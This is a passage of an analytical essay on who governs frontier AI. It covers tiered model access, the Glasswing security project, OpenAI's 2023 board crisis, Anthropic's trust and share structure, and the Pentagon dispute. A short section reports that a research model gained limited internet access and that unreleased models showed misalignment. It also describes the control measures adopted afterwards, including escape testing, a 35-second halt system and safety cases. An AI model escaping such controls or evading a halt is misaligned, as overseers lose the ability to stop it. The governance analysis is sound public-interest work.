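| Vetted users | Applicants who pass published checks | Use it for approved kinds of sensitive work | Anthropic's programme from October |
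| Filtered public service | Nearly anyone | Use it for whatever the filters and terms allow | Fable 5 |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough chips | Run it privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards | Kimi K3 |

Each level generally admits more people than the one above it but doesn't always let each person do more. A Glasswing partner can use Mythos 5 for security work that Fable 5's filters would block. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can change the model, which no Glasswing partner can do with Mythos 5.

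At the three middle levels, the developer can tighten the filters or cut off a user after discovering a problem. A user who depends on the model for security could also lose access because the developer makes a mistake or a government orders the cutoff.

### Staff use the model first

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, both to test them and to do their own work. Anthropic's staff had been finding software flaws with Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, and many partners had also been using it for weeks. During such periods, a small group can do things that nobody else can, and other people may not know that the model exists.

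We can estimate how much a lead of this kind is worth from the work of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR uses a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If one group's model is L months ahead of everyone else's, its time horizon is longer by this factor:

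2^(L / 3.6)

A two-month lead multiplies the length of the tasks a model can manage by about 1.5, and a six-month lead by about 3.2. Public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours in November. A group with a two-month lead could therefore give its model tasks of about 40 hours, a full working week. With a six-month lead, the tasks could take about 86 hours, just over two working weeks.

Both leads resemble real delays in this case. After the April announcement, the public waited two months for Fable 5, and individuals waited six months before they could apply for Mythos models with fewer restrictions on security work.

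The calculation assumes that capability grows smoothly at METR's rate and that the group's model is two or six months ahead of the best model anyone else can use. If a rival has already released an equally good model, the lead is zero, however long the first developer holds its model back. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the factors could be quite different for hacking, biology or political strategy. Tripling a model's time horizon also doesn't make it three times as useful, since people can often split a long job into shorter ones.

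A delay of the same length matters more when AI improves faster. If time horizons doubled only every seven months, a six-month lead would multiply them by 1.8 instead of 3.2. Developers that test a model for six months before release therefore create a much wider gap between the AI available to staff and the AI available to the public than they would at the slower rate.

A public release doesn't necessarily end the inequality either. Anthropic reported that its own protein specialists did parts of their drug design work about ten times faster with Mythos 5. At launch, similar requests from the public to Fable 5 would usually have been passed to Opus 4.8. Such an advantage in drug design is mainly scientific and commercial, but exclusive access to far more capable AI could help a small group seize power.

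### How large the jump in hacking ability was

The case for holding back Mythos Preview depends on how much better it was than the models attackers could already use. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that it was better than other models at finding flaws and called the project "a fantastic PR move". In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found some support for both sides. It distinguished finding a software flaw from exploiting one, which means working out how to use the flaw in an attack.

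Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this ability, into one index. It found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because testers used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

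Epoch was less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch thought the model's advantage was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves people a lot of checking.

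Epoch's findings support restricting the ability to build attacks. They also suggest that the organisations left out of Glasswing still had some means of defence, because public models could already find many flaws. CyberScoop reported that people had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, an Anthropic product that used the publicly available Opus 4.8.

### Did the defenders patch first?

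Restricted access gives defenders time. An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to find many, write a fix for each and get people to install it. If the company behind a popular operating system gets the model first, its fixes can protect people who have never heard of Mythos Preview. That time is limited, since in October open-weight models were only six or seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

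By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They could now find flaws faster than people could verify, report and fix them. In open-source software, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects, and only 97, about 6%, had a confirmed fix, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

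That figure is discouraging, but it dates from six weeks after the announcement and leaves out whatever the partners fixed in their own products. Still, a head start does little good if defenders spend it finding flaws without fixing them. More access to the model would not solve this by itself, because many open-source projects have few people to check and install fixes. Anthropic's first commitments included 25 times as much in usage credits as in donations. In August it added a $35 million fund, also in usage credits, to help open-source developers fix flaws.

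Schneier also objected that Anthropic withheld the details of the flaws and asked people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep these details secret until a flaw is fixed, because publishing them would help attackers. For many flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint of the details. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can check whether they match the hash. Until then, outsiders can't judge how serious the flaw is.

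### Why one company's choice is a problem

An organisation that Anthropic turned away bore the risk that the decision was a mistake. Anthropic might underestimate how many people relied on an obscure piece of software, or overlook a company that nobody on its staff knew. No law or industry standard set out who should get access first.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in who got access. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early access could give them an advantage over competitors that Anthropic left out. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, and noted that selective access lets developers make money from models they consider too dangerous for general release. After using up their free credits, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per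 million output tokens for Mythos Preview, more than twice the later price of Fable 5.

General release would also have been Anthropic's decision, and it would have exposed many people to attacks without their being asked. Like Seger and colleagues, Shevlane distinguishes wide access from a say in the rules. He adds that wide access may mostly help those who already have power. For example, an employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance, even if anyone can buy the software.

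Shevlane accepted that structured access could centralise power in developers' hands. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access while developers ran the service. This is a good idea in principle, but nobody had set such rules when Anthropic chose its partners in April.

Anthropic itself made a similar complaint after the June order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. It later added that defenders needed certainty about their access to powerful models. In June, most defenders had no such certainty about Anthropic's own decisions, because it did not yet have a formal application programme for Mythos 5.

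### Rules for deciding who gets access

Anthropic has since published detailed criteria. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, each loosening the filters for a different kind of security work.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals doing defensive work | Identity, a description of the work and basic account security | Two days |
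| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission | Evidence of past work or credentials, plus stricter security | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids | A detailed review with the US government | None |

With these rules, applicants can see what they need, and critics can dispute particular requirements. For example, a small testing firm without the usual industry credentials can still apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers. A new firm therefore has to wait, even if its staff are excellent.

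The programme provides very little means of appeal. Anyone Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but Anthropic decides again. It can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A proper appeal would go to somebody outside the team that refused the application, who would have to give written reasons by a deadline. Some reasons might have to stay vague to avoid showing criminals how to pass the checks.

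Someone outside the company could also decide who gets access. The US government already helps review applications for the highest tier, which is a check on Anthropic. But American agencies want the model for themselves, and foreign applicants have no say in choosing the government that reviews them. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing. Shevlane had proposed a central service that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use which abilities. A shared body could treat applicants consistently across companies, but it would also concentrate authority over access, and an organisation it wrongly refused could no longer try another developer.

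Anthropic set no date by which the restrictions on Mythos Preview would end or be reviewed. A time limit could make each restriction lapse after three months unless the developer published its reasons for renewing it. Three months is long enough to matter, because at METR's rate the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 in that period. The limit shouldn't force a developer to release something dangerous to everyone. When it ran out, the developer could admit more vetted users and keep the filters on the public version. The three months would have to start when staff began using the model for serious work, because the developer could otherwise extend its lead by delaying the announcement. Developers would therefore have to disclose when internal use began.

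## OpenAI's board and who decides inside a company

Particular people inside a company decide who may use its models, and rules about access only work if somebody can enforce them on those people. In most companies the board of directors has the final say, because it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, but he returned to the job within five days.

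### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit company to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept legal control of both. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the for-profit company but had no seat on the board.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman and president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Three resignations earlier that year had cut the board from nine members to six and the majority from five votes to four, so Sutskever and the outsiders had enough votes to remove a director.

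Around noon on Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman on a video call. Its stated reason was that he had not been consistently candid with it. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship, and within hours he and three senior researchers resigned. Microsoft, which had received almost no notice, said it remained committed to Murati and her team, according to O'Brien (2023).

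On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but let the deadline pass. On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire them both. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

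By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman their own new AI research team. In the end 745 of about 770 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Sutskever signed too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Shear, the board's own choice, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, as DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts.

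The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. The old board won some concessions, as Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back and Altman accepted an investigation by a law firm. In March 2024 the firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI never published a written report of the investigation.

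### Why the board lost

A mass resignation is usually a weak threat in this industry, because people who leave a frontier developer lose access to the chips and the models they work on. OpenAI's staff could have resumed much of their work at Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's compute and held a licence to its models. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that Microsoft had the people, the compute, the data and the rights to carry on alone. If they had left, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff.

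The 97% who signed may have had reasons other than trust in Altman's honesty. Many held shares, and the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' stock that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Toner later said many employees had also feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman.

The board may have lost because of bad tactics rather than a hopeless position. It told the staff almost nothing. Toner gave a fuller account only in May 2024, when she said Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. According to a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of evidence for the board before the dismissal. Showing some of it to Shear and the senior staff might have kept a few of them on the board's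 side, but Microsoft's offer and the share sale would still have been there.

### Formal and real authority

The standard terms for describing who decides inside an organization come from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Someone can have either without the other, which happens in the paper's model when the person with the right to decide relies on someone better informed.

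A boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss knows the answer, the boss chooses. If only the subordinate knows, the boss approves whatever the subordinate recommends, since a blind choice could be disastrous and their interests overlap enough to make the advice worth taking. If neither knows, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with this probability:

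(1 − E) × e

Suppose a part-time board learns enough to judge a fifth of the decisions that come before it, while the chief executive understands nine in ten. The chief executive then effectively makes 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the decisions, although the board has the formal right to make all of them. Hiding information from the board lowers the share of decisions it can judge and raises the share the chief executive makes, so Toner's complaints about missing information concerned power as well as courtesy. Better oversight also has a drawback in the model, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects.

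The model explains how Altman could run OpenAI day to day under a board with full legal power over him. It doesn't explain the reversal, because the directors had made a decision and acted on it on 17 November. Their decision failed because it could only last if other people kept working under it. Hart's point that owning a coal mine isn't worth much if its manager is indispensable fits this better. At OpenAI the staff were indispensable too, and they sided with Altman.

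### When 2% of the votes equals 49%

Shareholdings can be as misleading as legal rights. In a company with three shareholders, Ana might hold 49% of the votes, Ben 49% and Carla 2%. A proposal needs more than half the votes to pass. The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised in the 1960s, measures each voter's power by counting the winning groups that would lose without that voter.

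| Who votes in favour | Votes | Whose departure would defeat the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 98% | Ana or Ben |
| Ana and Carla | 51% | Ana or Carla |
| Ben and Carla | 51% | Ben or Carla |
| All three | 100% | Nobody's |

Each of them is pivotal two times out of six, so each has an index of one third. Carla has as much voting power as Ben, though he owns about 24 times as many shares. If Ana buys 2% of the company from Ben, she has 51% and wins every vote by herself, which leaves Ben with 47% of the company and no voting power.

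The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but with real shareholders this is rarely true. If Ana and Ben are siblings who always agree, Carla's 2% can never change the result. The index also covers only decisions made by vote. OpenAI's employees had no votes on the board in November 2023, so their index was zero.

### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Microsoft held about 27% of the business, the foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the rest. By 2026 Microsoft's stake was 23.3% and the foundation's 22.5%.

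Microsoft holds a slightly larger stake than the foundation, but it can't appoint any directors. The restructuring gave the foundation a special right to appoint all the company's directors and to replace them at any time, and that right does not shrink when its stake does.

Microsoft's power over OpenAI comes from its contracts. The 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's compute, which left OpenAI freer to buy elsewhere. The agreement also reduced the OpenAI board's control over Microsoft's access to models. Microsoft's earlier licence had excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people, and the board decided when OpenAI had reached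 it. Under the 2025 agreement, an independent panel had to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights covered models that came after it.

After the restructuring, discontented OpenAI staff could still leave for Microsoft, which has enormous compute and a licence to much of OpenAI's work. Staff used the threat of such a move to defeat the board in 2023.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI met several conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee remains part of the foundation and can order the company to halt a model's release, even when the model meets the company's own standards. The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't be a director of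 the company. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

These powers are stronger on paper than those of most companies' safety committees. But the foundation and the company started out with the same directors, including Altman, except for the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. This overlap leaves the foundation poorly placed to find out what the company's board has missed.

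Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, tried to undo all this in court. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business behind his back. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the foundation up to $150 billion, according to Ruwitch (2026). On 18 May 2026 a jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains, but the judge accepted its verdict. She said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

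The restructuring therefore stood without the jury ruling on Musk's allegations. As Musk pointed out when he announced an appeal, the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reproduces part of the verdict form). The case shows that a lawsuit to hold an AI company to its founding promises can fail because it was filed too late.

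### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its equivalent of the foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns almost none of the company, but it holds a special share, called Class T, that lets it elect directors. Its power grew in stages. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would first choose one of five directors, then two, then three.

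The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing introduces a rival to the trust's power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. But a single new share, Class F, will carry 50.1% of the votes on everything that goes to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. A company belonging to seven of Anthropic's co-founders will hold that share. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the drafts and found that the first confidential one left control with the trust and had no founders' share, which Anthropic added in a later draft.

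| Holder | What the holder can vote on |
|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes the majority of directors, and generally nothing else |
| Seven co-founders together | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% |
| Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters |
| Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost nothing |

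The ordinary shareholders have 49.9% of the votes but a Banzhaf index of zero, which puts them in Ben's position after Ana's purchase. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the special share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. A founder is pivotal when exactly three of the other six agree with them, which happens in 20 of the 64 ways those six can vote. The public's votes count only if the founders can't agree, in which case the special share's votes are split in proportion to everyone else's. The share has no expiry date, but it disappears once enough founders have left.

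Unlike the founders, Google and Amazon have no general vote at Anthropic, though they supply much of its compute and own a lot of its stock. Any influence they have over its decisions must come from supplying that compute.

Anthropic's trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him and rely on them to do it. In early October, the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Because the chief executive breaks ties, the trust's directors would have lost any vote in which each group voted together. Filling the empty seat would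 have given them a majority.

The trust can also be overridden. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Loops found no such override in the company's charter before the listing and presumed it was in the trust's own agreement, which is secret. According to thezvi, the structure in the prospectus allows the founders and employees to overrule the trust together. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

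Anthropic's rules would let its founders and staff overrule its trust by a vote, whereas OpenAI's founders and staff beat their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. A vote is more orderly, and allowing one may be wise in case the trustees prove foolish or somebody captures the trust. But the trust is weakest when the founders and staff are united, which is also when an outside check would be most useful.

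The trust might not want a confrontation anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and the directors it has chosen include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, though two of its chosen directors sit on a board committee for safety and risk. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations.

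### Who stopped work in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release and had put its largest training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system increased the compute needed for the work it covered by about a fifth. OpenAI also kept many jobs involving its Astra models paused until it could move them to more secure systems. Altman said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that would call for such a pause.

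The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes what OpenAI changed. Frontier training now has no live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually test whether they could get out. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough. A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

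These pauses are evidence that a leading developer can stop when it wants to, at considerable cost and in the middle of a race, but not that anybody could make it stop. No regulator is known to have ordered either pause, and the foundation's safety committee is not known to have used its power to halt a release against management's wishes. A system that stops a model in 35 seconds protects against the model but would do little if a chief executive told the operators to leave it running.

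Employees are best placed to notice such an order, and OpenAI's treatment of three of them is in dispute. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported.

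The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, but he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company with valuable secrets needs to control who passes them on, even to a trusted evaluator. But the company wrote the rules, investigated the breach and imposed the penalty. Whichever account is right, other employees will draw conclusions about what is safe to report.

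### What would hold against a determined chief executive?

The 2023 crisis is the only public case in which a frontier developer's board tried to remove a chief executive who fought back, and the board lost. One case can't show that boards will always lose, and OpenAI's was unusual, since few companies have a staff that another firm would hire in full over a weekend. A board would have a better chance if it prepared a successor whom the staff respected, gave its reasons on the first day and found out beforehand what its main supplier of compute would do, none of which OpenAI's directors did.

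Anthropic's trust would face much the same difficulty. It can elect a majority of the board, and those directors could legally dismiss Amodei. But the other founders include the company's chief compute officer and chief science officer, and the staff might well follow them. The trust would be in a far stronger position if the founders were divided. Its ability to influence the outcome of such a dispute is worth having, but it is probably less power than control of a board majority suggests.

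The attorneys general have an advantage over both boards because employees can't make them resign. They could ask a court to enforce the conditions on OpenAI, and a chief executive who defied the court would risk contempt. But they would have to learn about a breach first, and litigation is slow. Musk's case took about 21 months to reach a verdict about deadlines. The duty to serve the public is even harder to enforce, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting it.

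That leaves the staff, who have the best record of overturning a decision at the top of an AI company. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back their chief executive, and staff could use the same power to block a chief executive's decisions. A few hundred engineers who refused to train or release a model would be very hard to replace. But many people have to refuse together. OpenAI could not have fired all 745 employees who threatened to quit in 2023, but a company can easily fire a few researchers who refuse alone. Staff also have this power only while the company needs them, and a chief executive whose AI systems could do the engineers' work would have much less reason to fear a walkout.

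## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

A company can refuse a customer, just as staff can refuse their employer. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The government then tried to shut the company out of all federal and defence work, and the two sides were still in court late in the year.

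### What they disagreed about

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. DW reported that, before the dispute, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute and relies mostly on facts that neither side contested. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but they had always ruled out the two uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar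 wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, for different reasons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to run them. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, however well the model works.

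According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But the two sides could mean different things by "surveillance". Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A contract for all lawful uses would permit this wherever the law does, while Anthropic's terms would forbid it. The Pentagon's last offer didn't settle the dispute, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the new wording came with "legalese" that would let the department ignore the safeguards at will.

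### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Or he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders.

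Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier. He called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Some agencies cut off Claude that day.

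Hegseth made the label formal on 3 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The supporting risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. He finished it on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

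### What each side could do

Anthropic's most obvious power was its contract, which was weaker than the government's references to a corporate "veto" suggest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't technically enforce its limits or see how the department used Claude. Anthropic might therefore never have found out if an analyst had broken the terms.

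The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, but dropped this claim in court. Once Anthropic had delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. By contrast, Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 in June because it ran that service itself.

Anthropic's technical power came earlier, in training, when a developer can teach a model to refuse certain tasks. This happened by accident in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch obvious refusals but might miss some subtle ones. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had hidden anything.

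Anthropic could also have refused to supply newer models, which would have left the Pentagon with an ageing copy, like the hospital with Kimi K3. Amodei gave up most of this leverage when he promised a smooth handover.

The Pentagon, like any buyer, could switch to another supplier. Nobody disputed this, and Anthropic never asked a court to make the department keep using Claude. Switching was inconvenient because contractors had built Claude into their own products, but the department thought it could do so in six months.

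The government could do much more harm to Anthropic through its legal powers than as a customer. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures could cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the consequences of being associated with it.

Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with Anthropic was potentially the most dangerous part of the dispute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, so the order, taken literally, would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic could have lost most of its compute without the government seizing any chips. The government later conceded that no statute let Hegseth impose the ban.

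### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had labelled it under two laws. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, could find only one earlier public use of the powers in these laws.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
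| What that person might do | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 label. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by ordinary means. In August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that a company that openly insists on its contract terms isn't an adversary planning sabotage. The Pentagon's stated fears were hard to believe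 because it kept negotiating after the label and the government was interested in Claude Mythos Preview.

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and on 8 April it declined to suspend the label imposed under the 2018 law while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

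In September the majority upheld the label because Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, which it decided counts as manipulating the model's design, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

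The majority's reading gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the department could in principle exclude any developer over a refusal it dislikes. It would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

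Anthropic filed that request on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the full court had not decided whether to hear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to hear it because the court had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

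Going into December, the Pentagon could therefore bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The same contractors could use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies could also use it. Michael could say in early September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because one label survived when Judge Lin struck down the other (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

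### Who should decide what the military does with AI?

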